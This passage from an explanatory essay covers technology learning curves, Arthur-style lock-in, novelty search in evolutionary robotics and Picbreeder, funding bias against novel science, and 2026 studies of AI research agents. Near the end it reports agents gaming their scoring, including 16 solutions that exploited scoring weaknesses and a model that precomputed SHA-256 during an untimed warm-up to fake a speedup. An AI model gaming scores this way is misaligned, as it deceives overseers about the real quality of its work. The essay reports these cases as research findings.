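The verdict also depends on the learning rate, which nobody can measure well for a technology with hardly any history. At 20 per cent instead of 26, the technology reaches parity at 74 units instead of 24 and breaks even at about 230 instead of about 75. If the wartime finding carried over, so that half of the fall in cost (on a logarithmic scale) would have happened anyway, use alone would cut the cost by only 14 per cent per doubling and would take about 590 units to reach parity. A buyer could get the other half of the fall for free by waiting.

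### Options that stayed expensive

If a technology's learning curve is steep enough, a subsidy raises sales, experience then lowers the cost, and the lower cost raises sales again without further subsidy. But subsidies have sometimes achieved very little. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) contrasts solar power, where this loop operated, with nuclear power, where it did not. Its explanation is that the costs of simpler technologies tend to fall faster with experience. That is plausible, since factories make identical solar panels by the million, while a nuclear plant is a huge construction project, but two cases can't establish it.

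Concentrating solar power is a closer comparison. It uses mirrors to focus sunlight and run a steam turbine, and Spain paid guaranteed prices for it in the late 2000s. Its electricity has become 72 per cent cheaper since 2010, according to TaiyangNews' *IRENA: Renewables Save $480 Billion in Fossil Fuel Costs In 2025*, while electricity from solar panels has become 89 per cent cheaper. IRENA puts the 2025 costs at $115 per megawatt-hour for concentrating solar power and $44 for solar panels. These figures imply that both cost roughly $400 in 2010, so someone comparing them on price alone that year would have had no reason to prefer either.

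Concentrating solar plants can store heat and sell electricity after dark, so they don't offer the same product as solar panels. The comparison also can't show that concentrating solar has a flatter learning curve than panels. Builders installed vastly more panels, and under Wright's law a technology stops getting cheaper when people stop buying it. The same disappointing price could result from costs that fall slowly with production or from buyers giving up too soon.

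Sometimes only part of a technology's cost falls with experience. Wind turbines have become about 4 per cent cheaper a year, but Baumgärtner and Farmer found no decline in the average cost of the rest of a wind project, including installation and permits, over almost three decades. They therefore expect the cost of wind electricity to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. In the parity example, if 1.2 of the challenger's starting cost of 4 were labour and land that never got cheaper, the challenger could not reach the incumbent's cost of 1, however much anyone spent on it. An optimiser that extrapolated the early fall in the total cost would wrongly expect the challenger to reach parity.

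Established options also reach limits. *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing* (1994) models an agent whose gains from practice with any one technology are bounded. In this model, the agent's output can grow in the long run only if it repeatedly switches to better technologies, losing some of its accumulated skill each time.

### A planner with two best answers

The parity example assumed that the planner knew the curve. Way and colleagues ask what a planner should do when progress is uncertain. Two technologies can each meet a fixed demand K, and the planner decides how much to make with each. The cost of each technology follows Wright's law, multiplied by a random shock. The planner minimises

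expected total cost + λ × variance of total cost,

where λ measures aversion to risk.

Harry Markowitz's theory of investment uses the same kind of objective for shares. Buying a share does not normally improve the company, so there is one best mix, and it changes gradually as the investor's estimates change. Producing more of one technology, however, makes it cheaper, which is a reason to concentrate production, while uncertainty is a reason to spread it out.

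Way and colleagues found three regimes. If one technology is much better, or the planner is indifferent to risk, the planner should make everything with a single technology. If the planner is strongly averse to risk, there is one best plan, a balanced mix. Between these conditions, there are two good plans, each relying mainly on a different technology, and the mixtures between them are worse than either.

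In that region, a tiny change in an estimate reverses the answer. In one of the paper's examples, technology A has an experience exponent of 0.5 and λ is 0.25. The best plan makes roughly 80 per cent of output with A if B's exponent is below about 0.71, and roughly 80 per cent with B if it is just above. A planner who has measured B's exponent as 0.70, give or take 0.02, knows that one technology should make most of the output but not which one. Choosing the wrong one would matter little at first, since the two plans have almost the same value at the switching point, but more later, because whichever technology the planner picks pulls ahead.

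*Lock-in* usually means staying with an option because past use has made it cheap, even though another would be better in the long run. Way and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a situation where investing in the fast-learning technology would be optimal only if demand were higher. A planner locked in by this definition has made no error, and the remedy is a larger market.

Their main example compares a mature incumbent with a young challenger that costs twice as much. The incumbent has a hundred times the challenger's cumulative production and an exponent of 0.15, while the challenger's exponent is 0.2. The planner should make everything with the incumbent unless demand is at least 20 times the challenger's cumulative production. Higher demand, a lower starting cost, faster learning and less volatile progress all favour the challenger. More surprisingly, so does greater risk aversion,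 because a more risk-averse planner wants some of each technology as a hedge.

These thresholds are probably too low, which favours the challenger. The model charges every unit in the period at the cost reached by the end of it, so it leaves out the higher cost of the early units, which dominated the parity example. In this example, a risk-neutral planner switches to the challenger at a demand of about 40, but at about 130 if each unit is charged at its own cost as production proceeds.

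Discounting can also reverse the plan. With two periods of 30 to 40 years each and little aversion to risk, the planner should use only the challenger from the start if the discount rate is 0.1 per period, but only the incumbent in both periods if the rate is 1.0. Over 35 years, a rate of 1.0 is only about 3 per cent a year, which many governments and almost all firms would consider normal or low.

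### Lock-in with and without a planner

Real markets have no single planner. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) analyses what happens when each buyer chooses separately. The economist Brian Arthur had already described the mechanism in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. In the model, two kinds of buyer arrive in random order. One kind naturally prefers technology A and the other prefers B, but each technology improves with every adoption, and every buyer takes whichever is better at the time.

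At first buyers take their favourites, so A's lead over B goes up and down like a running tally of coin tosses. Suppose each buyer's natural preference can offset a lead of up to ten adoptions. Once chance arrivals put A more than ten ahead, buyers who prefer B choose A too, and from then on its lead only grows. Arthur showed that one technology takes the whole market with probability one, and that the order of arrival determines which. If returns to adoption shrink instead, the leader gets less attractive and the market settles at an even split.

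The technology that wins may not be the one that would have been better with equal development. In Arthur's example, steam, electric and petrol cars competed in the 1890s, and petrol gained its decisive edge between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead of the steam cars of the day. A 1970 NASA study concluded that a steam car could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. Arthur warned against relying too heavily on such engineering claims. Steam cars never had the century of development that would settle the question, and the same lack of evidence weakens most historical claims of lock-in to a worse technology.

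A small subsidy achieves nothing after lock-in. In the parity example, taking 1 off the challenger's price of 4 still leaves it three times as expensive as the incumbent, so nobody switches and the challenger gains no experience. Arthur thought that a government with a clear favourite should act early, before the market tips, but he doubted that governments could easily tell which technology deserved support. In 1983 he gave solar energy as an example of a technology whose eventual returns were hard to judge.

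A planner who controlled every choice and calculated perfectly would do better on average than Arthur's market, but could still settle on the worse technology. Cowan (1991), in *Tortoises and Hares*, showed this for two technologies of unknown merit that improve with use, a problem that the Gittins index solves. One technology comes to dominate, and an unlucky early run can make the planner abandon the better one, as in the earlier examples of incomplete learning. That technology then stops getting cheaper while its rival improves with every adoption, so even if the planner later suspects a mistake, going back may not be worthwhile.

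### Whose savings count

So far, one buyer has paid for the experience and collected the savings. Suppose instead that 20 firms each need 5 units in total and that any firm can use what the others learn. If they all choose the challenger, together they make 100 units and spend about 11 less than they would have on the incumbent. A firm that switches alone pays 12.4 for its 5 units, which would have cost 5 with the incumbent. No firm will go first, even with perfect foresight and no discounting, because each firm's objective counts its own extra spending but not the savings it creates for the others.

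Patents let pioneers charge for some of those savings, but Arthur thought they were only partly effective. Latecomers can easily bypass a patent on a narrow design, and a patent on a whole technology, such as steam propulsion, discourages others from exploring it.

In *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011), the economist Daron Acemoglu shows that the problem affects research as well as production. Until the early 2000s, nearly all research on road vehicles went into petrol engines, although many people expected a large market for alternatives some day. He argues that this happened because an improvement to a petrol engine earns money at once, while an improvement to an electric car earns nothing until the market arrives. By then someone else will probably have made a better version and will take the return, even though society still benefits from the earlier step.

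In Acemoglu's two-period model, a scientist divides one unit of time between a technology already on sale and an alternative that has no market yet. In the second period, the alternative replaces the current technology with probability p. Before then, with probability v, other scientists improve on the scientist's work and collect all the later income. Acemoglu does not specify a formula for the chance of success. If it is the square root of the time spent, each improvement raises quality by half, and p and v are both 0.5, the scientist would spend about 4 per cent of the time on the alternative, while a planner who counts the value to everyone would spend 13 per cent. If v rises to 0.9, the scientist's share falls to 0.2 per cent and the planner's rises to 15 per cent. The scientist spends less because others are more likely to take the later income, and the planner spends more because more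 people will build on an early step.

The model assumes that nobody can improve a technology in the second period unless the scientist has improved it in the first. If others could have started from scratch, this assumption exaggerates the loss from skipping the first step. Acemoglu acknowledges that the historical delays do not prove too little research went into alternatives, since nobody knows the returns each kind of research would have had.

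Acemoglu's partial remedy is a diverse group of researchers. Some of them work on a neglected technology because they like it, have the right skills or are unusually optimistic about its future. Their choices do not maximise profit, but these researchers do some of the exploration that profit-seeking leaves out.

Samuel Kortum's *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"* (2012) agrees that markets neglect alternatives but questions whether diversity is the answer. In its simpler model, innovation is easier in the alternative technology because researchers have left more opportunities untouched. Suppose the alternative has a 10 per cent chance each year of becoming the mainstream technology, research on it is twice as productive, and the interest rate is 3 per cent. An innovation in the alternative is then worth about 77 per cent as much to society as one in the mainstream, because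 it isn't used until the alternative becomes mainstream, but the same effort produces twice as many. The planner therefore puts all research into the alternative. If the mainstream, with everyone working on it, would produce an innovation every five years on average, the market puts only about 18 per cent of research into the alternative, so the planner's research is less diverse than the market's.

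Kortum also doubted that competition keeps researchers out. In Acemoglu's model, each battery researcher gains less in a crowded field, because a rival will soon surpass any invention. Kortum conjectured that a crowd would attract more people, because researchers learn from one another and need each other's components. On this view, electric cars lacked a critical mass of battery researchers. He called this speculative, and neither economist tested the idea against data. If a field does need critical mass, a few enthusiasts scattered across many neglected technologies may not get any of them started, and a funder would do better to concentrate money on one or two.

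The factory controller faces the same problem as the 20 firms. If its objective is the plant's own cost, it may be right to reject a process that would save money for the industry as a whole, and more patience or better forecasts would not change that. Its designers could widen the objective to include other plants' savings, or pay the plant for the experience it creates. Rewarding newness itself would be a crude substitute, because a process whose cost never falls would earn as much as one whose cost falls as that of solar panels did.

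## Why rewarding only progress can miss the goal: novelty search

In every example so far, someone could name the untried option. An engineer proposed the new process, and Weitzman's searcher could see all the boxes. Often nobody can name the option in advance, as when a designer wants a robot to walk but doesn't know which controller settings will work. A computer then has to find the settings by repeatedly altering the ones it has and using a score to choose which alterations to keep. The obvious score is how close each one comes to the goal.

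### The dead end near the goal

Suppose a robot in a maze has to reach a goal 10 metres due north of its starting point. A corridor runs north but stops at a wall 2 metres short of the goal. The only route to the goal starts at a door to the south and loops round the outside.

An *evolutionary algorithm* could search for a controller that drives the robot to the goal. It starts with a population of random controllers, runs each one in the maze and gives it a score, its *fitness*. It then copies the highest-scoring controllers, with small random changes, to make the next generation, and repeats the process. If fitness is closeness to the goal at the end of a run, a robot stuck in the north corridor finishes 2 metres away and scores well. A robot that goes through the south door finishes perhaps 15 metres away, so the algorithm discards its controller. After some generations nearly every robot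 ends up in the corridor, and no small change to any of their controllers raises the score.

A measure of progress is *deceptive* when steady improvement on it leads the search into a dead end. The robot at the south door is a *stepping stone*, a result that scores poorly but from which the search can reach a much better one. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare deception to a Chinese finger trap, where pulling your fingers apart fails and you must first push them together. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't solve it in a reasonable time. Search that rewards progress therefore fails on deceptive problems by definition, and the open question is how common such problems are.

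### The algorithm

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the goal. Novelty here means difference from earlier behaviour. In each generation the algorithm does the following:

1. It runs each controller and records its behaviour as a list of numbers. In the maze, these are the coordinates where the robot ends up.
2. It finds the k most similar behaviours among the current population and an *archive* of past behaviours.
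3. It scores the controller by its average distance from those k neighbours.
4. It adds the behaviour to the archive if the score is above a threshold.
5. It copies the highest-scoring controllers, with small random changes, to make the next generation.

The algorithm also checks whether any robot has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop. The score in step 3 is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

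where x is the new behaviour, μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour, and dist is a measure of difference that the designer chooses. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15. With k = 2, a robot in the crowded corridor might have neighbours 0.1 and 0.3 metres away and so score 0.2. The robot at the south door, whose nearest neighbours are 6 and 8 metres away, would score 7. The algorithm therefore copies the second robot, and its descendants start from the door. As more robots end up there, the score for stopping at the door falls, and the only way to score well is to go further round the loop.

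Novelty search still has an objective in the broad sense, since it ranks its options by a quantity, but it does not measure progress towards the goal.

Novelty search doesn't have to try every possible controller, because a vast number of them leave the robot in the same place and the walls limit the places it can reach. Lehman and Stanley also use a method called NEAT, which starts with small neural networks and occasionally adds neurons and connections, so simple behaviours tend to come before complicated ones. When a robot is learning to walk, the first controllers all fall over, and a new way of falling earns a high score. Once the search has used up the easy ways to fall, the only way to do something new is to stay upright for longer.

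### Mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley used NEAT with the same settings throughout and changed only whether they scored controllers on novelty, on progress or, in the mazes, at random. They ran each method 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations (trials of one controller) per run. On the walking robot, they ran novelty and progress scoring 50 times each.

| Test | Novelty | Progress | Random score |
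|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze: runs that solved it | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze: average evaluations needed | 18,274 | 56,334 | |
| Hard maze: runs that solved it | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Walking robot: average distance | 4.04 m | 2.88 m | |
| Walking robot: best distance | 13.7 m | 6.8 m | |

In the hard maze, rewarding controllers for closeness to the goal worked no better than rewarding them at random. Novelty search solved the maze in about 35,000 evaluations on average.

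Lehman and Stanley also tested the two searches on a simulated two-legged robot whose only sensors detected each foot's contact with the ground. They left out the help that researchers usually build in, such as enforced symmetry between the legs. The robot had 15 simulated seconds to walk. One search rewarded its distance from the start, while novelty search compared gaits by the position of the robot's centre of mass, recorded every second. More than 40 per cent of the runs that rewarded distance settled on a gait of fewer than four steps. Novelty search found a rhythmic gait in 80 per cent of its runs.

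The average gain was only about a metre, and novelty search's results varied much more from run to run. Novelty search also does not reward refining a good gait once it has found one, so Lehman and Stanley suggest using its best results to start a search that rewards progress. They chose the mazes for their misleading dead ends, so the maze results show how much harm deception can do but give little evidence of how often it occurs.

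### What the designer gives away

The goal in the maze is a position, and the designer set novelty search to look for new positions. That choice supplied part of the solution, because the search might have failed if the designer had recorded only how often the robot turned.

Lehman and Stanley tested how much the results depended on this choice. Recording the robot's position 200 times during a run, instead of once at the end, made no significant difference in the hard maze. Dividing the maze into squares and treating all positions in a square as the same also made no significant difference, unless the squares were very large. With only four squares, novelty search still consistently solved the maze, but more slowly. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, however, novelty search succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs. Robots on opposite sides of a wall could then count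 as identical, so the search failed to recognise intermediate steps towards a solution as new.

All of these descriptions concern position, so the tests don't show what would happen with an irrelevant description. Lehman and Stanley advise designers to ignore differences in behaviour that have nothing to do with the goal, which a designer can do only by knowing roughly what the goal requires. The objection doesn't account for the result in the hard maze, though. The search that rewarded progress also measured the robot's final position, and it did far worse even though its designer had given it the location of the goal.

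*Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2015) reports that researchers have since found ways to describe behaviour without knowledge of the task, for example by extracting the description automatically from a robot's sensor readings and motor commands. But a description that includes everything relevant will usually also include much that is irrelevant, which causes another problem.

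### Too many new things to do

When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, robots could wander into empty space, and each slightly different direction counted as new. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding progress did no better, solving it in 2 of 100.

Gomes and colleagues report that earlier experiments found novelty search struggles when the range of possible behaviours is vast, because it spends much of its effort on regions that don't matter. They tested the method on six mazes, running each version 30 times on each maze. The share of the space that a robot never needed to enter ranged from about 30 per cent in a maze like Lehman and Stanley's to 99.5 per cent in one with no outer boundary.

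Across the six mazes, the two most successful versions combined novelty with progress, and both solved the mazes significantly more often than novelty or progress alone. One added the two scores with equal weight. The other used a standard method for pursuing two aims at once without fixing a weight for each. Giving novelty three-quarters of the weight worked little better than using novelty alone. Later methods that keep the best solution of each kind also combine novelty with progress.

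Gomes and colleagues tried combining novelty with progress by giving a novelty score only to controllers in the top half for progress, and zero to the rest. This beat pure novelty search in the less deceptive mazes but did worse in the highly deceptive ones, where the route to the goal leads through positions that score badly on progress. A firm that funds unusual ideas only if they already perform better than average applies the same filter, and would reject ideas that perform badly at first but lead to better ones.

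### Aiming at pictures that people had already found

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and NEAT generated the next 15 by altering them. Each image came from a small neural network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its shade or colour. Users could publish an image for others to continue breeding. Most networks of this kind draw meaningless blobs, but users found thousands of interesting images, including cars, butterflies and a skull.

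The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users had picked these images because they liked them, without trying to make a skull. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, used six of the published images as targets. They kept Picbreeder's own software but replaced the human user with a score for resemblance to the target and increased the population from 15 to 150. They ran the search 20 times for each image, with up to 30,000 generations per run.

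| Image | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections in the original network | Successful runs | Average generations when successful | Average connections when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 5 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 16 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 12 | 0 of 20 | | |
| Butterfly | 90 | 75 | 0 of 20 | | |
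| Skull | 74 | 57 | 0 of 20 | | |

The software could draw these images, since it had done so before. The score for resemblance compared the shade of each pixel and the contrast between neighbouring pixels. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate score would have made things worse. For roughly the first seven generations, the ancestors of the eye looked nothing like an eye, so a more accurate score would have rated them even lower. To check whether the score was at fault, they gave the search the correct network structure for the simple pattern and left only five weights to adjust. It then succeeded in 19 of 20 runs.

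The comparison is not entirely fair. The line of descent that led to the skull took 74 generations of 15 images, about 1,100 in all, whereas a failed run examined 4.5 million. But the 1,100 leave out every other image that Picbreeder's users looked at. Those users would also have been happy with a car or an apple, and finding something interesting is much easier than finding one particular thing. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that people who come to the site looking for a specific image are often frustrated, and that breeding the skull again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. So the experiment shows that resemblance is a poor guide to these images, but not that a search without a target would find them again.

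Picbreeder also depended on people, who have a sense of which unfinished images are promising. Novelty search has nothing like that.

### The same picture from a different network

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, did reproduce the skull by aiming at it. They converted the Picbreeder network into an equivalent one with regular layers, replaced its weights with random numbers and trained it by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. The trained network's skull looked identical to the original.

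This weakens the lesson from the earlier failures. A search that made random changes and kept the best could not reach the skull, but one that calculated which way to adjust every weight could. Whether a measure of progress is deceptive therefore depends on the search method as well as the goal. It also depends on the form of the solution, because gradient descent failed when Kumar and colleagues ran it on the original network without converting it to layers.

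The two networks work very differently inside. Each neuron calculates a value for every pixel, so researchers can display its output as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, a symmetrical pattern appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves of the skull match only at the final layer, and the layers before it contain a disorganised patchwork. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation*, meaning that the network builds the same thing several times in separate pieces, which interfere with one another.

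Kumar and colleagues showed the difference by changing one weight at a time in each network. In the Picbreeder network, many weights each control one recognisable feature, such as how far the mouth opens or whether one eye winks. In the trained network, changing any weight distorts the skull in a meaningless way. Both networks would score perfectly on their output, but only the Picbreeder network is a good starting point for drawing a different face.

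Kumar and colleagues attribute this mainly to the order of discovery. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared long before anything like a face, and a face appeared before the skull, so later networks inherited the earlier structure. Gradient descent went straight to the skull without first building up these regularities. Other evidence suggests that the target matters more than the choice between NEAT and gradient descent. Woolley and Stanley's successful runs used NEAT and still produced networks larger than the originals. Novelty search solved the medium maze with networks about a third as large as those from the search that rewarded progress. *On the Benefits of Divergent Search for Evolved Representations*, a review of such experiments, also reports more compact solutions from novelty search.

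This evidence is limited and comes from small networks. Kumar and colleagues analysed three Picbreeder images in depth, and say that they are not arguing for Picbreeder's method over ordinary training. They suspect that large language models have the same defect, and point out that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but miscounted chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make that mistake, but they acknowledge that nobody knows whether its internal structure is better or whether more training data has merely hidden the defect.

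### Do ambitious goals hide the way to themselves?

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, generalise from these results: "Most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves." They define an objective as a description of where the search should end up, so novelty doesn't count as one. They argue that the further a goal is from what the system can already do, the less measuring closeness to it helps in finding the next step.

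Their best evidence is a test on 360 randomly generated mazes, whose shortest routes ranged from 10 to 100 steps. They ran each method ten times on every maze, evolving short programs instead of neural networks. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than rewarding progress did, and it held up better as the routes got longer. Because nobody had designed these mazes to mislead, they are a fairer sample than the earlier two. But all the methods did worse on longer routes, and none reliably solved more than a few of the mazes with routes above 80 steps. So the test supports the claim that measures of progress become less useful as goals get harder, but it also shows that novelty search becomes less useful when someone wants one specific, distant result.

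Lehman and Stanley also appeal to history. Natural evolution produced flight without aiming at it, and mathematics, art and technology have no single final goal. These examples are suggestive, but they don't show whether a search with a fixed goal would have done worse with the same time and resources. Individual inventors also often have definite goals, even if technology as a whole does not.

The word "most" is the weakest part of the claim. Testing it would require a representative list of ambitious goals and a record of which ones people or machines had reached by steady improvement, which mazes can't provide. The answer would also change whenever search methods improved, because the skull would be an ambitious goal for one method and an easy one for another. A safer claim is that a system should not assume the option closest to the goal today is the best one to build on.

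### Searchers that cannot plan

The searches that novelty search beat were all myopic. A far-sighted system would not need a reward for novelty to leave the north corridor, because the value of information could be reason enough to try the south door, whereas running into the wall again would give it no new information. The novelty score is a crude substitute for calculating that value.

Some people go further and conclude from novelty search that agents with stable, consistent goals will lose out to searchers that chase whatever is new. An agent is *coherent*, in the decision theorists' sense, if its choices amount to maximising the expected value of one fixed quantity. Such an agent can want novelty for its own sake, and almost any coherent agent has a reason to look for new things anyway, because what it learns will usually help it pursue its goal. And if someone proved that incoherent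 searchers get better results, a coherent agent could run one as a tool, as an engineer does when using novelty search to find a good gait.

Defenders of the bolder conclusion can reply that planning takes computation, and a real agent has a limited supply. If searching for novelty gives better results for the same computation, an agent that keeps handing its decisions to novelty searchers may eventually have no other way of deciding. Animals and people survive even though their choices are not coherent and a clever trader could exploit many of them with a series of deals certain to leave them worse off. This shows that living things can manage without coherence, but not that a coherent rival with the same resources would lose.

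Both sides accept that a planner with unlimited computation would explore as much as it should, and that the searches in these experiments could not plan. They disagree about whether planning or novelty search does better when computation is scarce. It is usually impossible to predict what a slightly altered neural network will do without running it, so a planner would need a model that forecasts behaviour from the network's weights. Bayesian optimisation builds a rough model of this kind, but its usual one-step lookahead would undervalue a stepping stone whose benefits are many steps away. A planner could also choose among search methods instead of individual trials, but novelty might turn out to be the best guide to that choice too. The experiments described here cannot settle the disagreement because none of them included a searcher that plans.

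The answer depends heavily on how much time and money each trial takes. A simulated run through a maze takes almost none of either, so it makes sense to skip the planning and try tens of thousands of controllers. The factory's trial takes a month and adds £4 to the cost of each unit. At one trial a month, running as many trials as novelty search needed for the hard maze would take about 2,900 years.

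## What selection does to novel ideas in science and in AI research agents

A research project is more like the factory's trial than a run through a maze. It takes months or years, so funders, reviewers and editors have to choose between ideas before anyone knows which will work. AI agents, which are language models that can read papers, write code and run experiments, now make some of the same choices. Several studies in 2026 measured how novel the agents' work is.

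### Slow recognition for novel papers

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, tracked citations to 1,056,936 research articles from 2001 over 14 years. They counted an article as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier article had cited together, and scored it higher the less the two journals had in common. Only 11 per cent of the articles contained a new pair.

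The researchers compared the most novel 1 per cent of articles in each field with articles that had no new pairs, controlling for field, authorship and length of reference list. Citation counts varied 15 per cent more among the highly novel articles. Their odds of being among the 1 per cent most cited in their field were 40 per cent higher, which raises a 1 per cent chance to about 1.4 per cent.

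In the first three years after publication, highly novel articles were less likely than others to be among the most cited. From the fourth year they were more likely to be, and their advantage kept growing. Moderately novel articles had a clear advantage only when the researchers counted at least nine years of citations. Highly novel articles also appeared in journals whose Impact Factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles, was 18 per cent lower.

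A funder that judges scientists on two or three years of citations, the usual window, will therefore tend to rank those who do highly novel work too low. One that waits ten years will tend to rank them higher. Both funders want the most citations and differ only in how long they count, like the myopic and far-sighted controllers in the factory. A funder that must decide after five years whether to renew a grant can't wait ten years, so it needs some way to estimate the later count.

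New pairs of journals in a paper's references are a rough measure of novelty. A paper with a radical idea scores zero if it cites the usual journals, and a routine paper with one odd reference may score well. The sample also contains only published articles, so it can't show what happened to novel projects that nobody funded.

### Reviewers and funders

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied that earlier stage. They ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise.

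Because the assignment was random, only chance could have given harsher reviewers more of the novel proposals. But novelty was not random. The most novel proposals may have been vaguer or less likely to succeed, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the reviewers were wrong. Even accurate reviewers could mislead a funder if they scored each proposal on its average result, because a funder that can try several projects should sometimes start with a long shot, as Weitzman's searcher does.

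Funders choose which scientists to support, and can also change what those scientists attempt. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two groups of life scientists. One had appointments from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives its investigators long horizons and tolerates early failure. The other had grants from the US National Institutes of Health, with short review cycles, deliverables fixed in advance and renewal rules that were unforgiving of failure. The researchers weighted the second group to resemble the first in past achievement, then compared how each group's work changed over time. The Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and the direction of their research suggested that they were exploring new lines of inquiry. Azoulay told MIT News that researchers have to believe a short-term failure won't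 count against them.

Even with the matching, the institute may have picked people who were about to do better anyway. The two kinds of funding also differ in several ways, so the study can't separate the effect of tolerating failure from that of, say, the length of the review cycle. If the effect is real, though, it came without any reward for novelty itself. The scientists had longer to make an idea work, and they took more risks, as a far-sighted optimiser would.

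Selection can also narrow a whole field. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured the range of topics in AI papers on a large preprint site. They concluded that diversity had stagnated, and that research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research. Companies concentrated on deep learning, the method behind language models. Many of its key ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s but were impractical until the 2010s, when researchers had enough data and could use graphics chips developed for video games. Success then attracted money, data and better tools, which made the method more attractive still. This is the feedback that Arthur described for cars and other technologies. It's hard to call the concentration a mistake, because deep learning has since achieved so much, but nobody knows what a broader field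 would have found.

### What AI agents propose

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, used five agent designs and five language models to generate 219,655 research ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. Each run started from five human-written papers on one topic, and four of the designs could search for more. Tang and Yang asked for novelty in every prompt, and in one they demanded ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

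To measure novelty, Tang and Yang turned each idea and paper into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. *Breadth* is the average distance between ideas in the same research area. They also measured how far each idea lay from the average position of its five starting papers, and compared this with the same distance for later human papers that cited at least one of the five.

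| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The AI ideas were 7.5 per cent narrower than the human papers and stayed about 21 per cent closer to where they started. The citation score is the weakest of the four measures. Nobody has cited the AI ideas, so Tang and Yang used the citations of the 20 most similar human papers instead. When they tested this method on human papers, its predictions correlated only weakly with actual citations (0.155).

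The agents mostly proposed new methods for research questions already in the starting papers. Of their ideas, 90.4 per cent used a method that was absent from those papers, but only 10.5 per cent had a research question that was absent.

Of the five designs, Agent Laboratory told its agents most strongly to be unlike earlier work. It moved furthest from the starting papers, with a distance of 0.382, but had the lowest breadth, 0.541. The instruction moved the agents away from earlier work, but they ended up closer to one another. Novelty search prevents this kind of crowding by comparing each new behaviour with the rest of the population.

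Four of the five models were small by 2026 standards, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced ideas that were narrower still, at 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers. Its ideas also stayed closer to the starting papers, although their citation score was about the same as the human one. One larger model is not enough to show a trend, but its results don't suggest that size alone solves the problem.

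Part of the gap may come from how the comparison was made. An agent that has to base an idea on five papers will tend to propose something between them, while scientists also draw on years of other reading. The human papers are also the ones that people finished and published. A fairer test would give scientists the same five papers and ask them for an idea on the spot.

### What agents do when a score guides them

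In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined finished work instead of proposals. Seven leading models worked on 36 engineering tasks, such as making code run faster or training a better model, with 2 to 12 hours for each. Each model attempted each task three times, and a program scored every submission. The researchers kept each model's highest-scoring attempt at each task, which gave 252 solutions. A language model sorted these into types, and people then checked every solution it had labelled novel.

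The largest group, 111 solutions, stacked several known techniques on a standard approach. Sixteen exploited a weakness in the scoring, and three were novel. One of these predicted the next video frame by working out how parts of the picture were moving and shifting them accordingly. All three combined familiar components in a way the task's usual approaches did not suggest.

In a related experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up SHA-256, a calculation that produces a digital fingerprint of a file. It did the calculation during the untimed warm-up and returned the stored answer once timing began. Its best score rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the calculation was no faster.

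The figure of three in 252 understates how often the agents tried something new. Keeping only the best of three attempts discarded any original one that scored worse than a routine one, as would be expected of a score-driven search. People also checked only the solutions labelled novel, so any novel ones that the sorting missed were not counted. On the other hand, the score did not reward novelty, and with a few hours available and known techniques that reliably raised the score, an efficient optimiser might well have combined those techniques too.

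But *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents explore too little even to maximise their own scores. The study gave four agents the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks, standard tests such as forecasting forest carbon or spotting dead trees in images. Each agent had eight powerful chips and 12 hours to improve on the published result. At least one agent succeeded on every benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved the results by 10.4 per cent on average.

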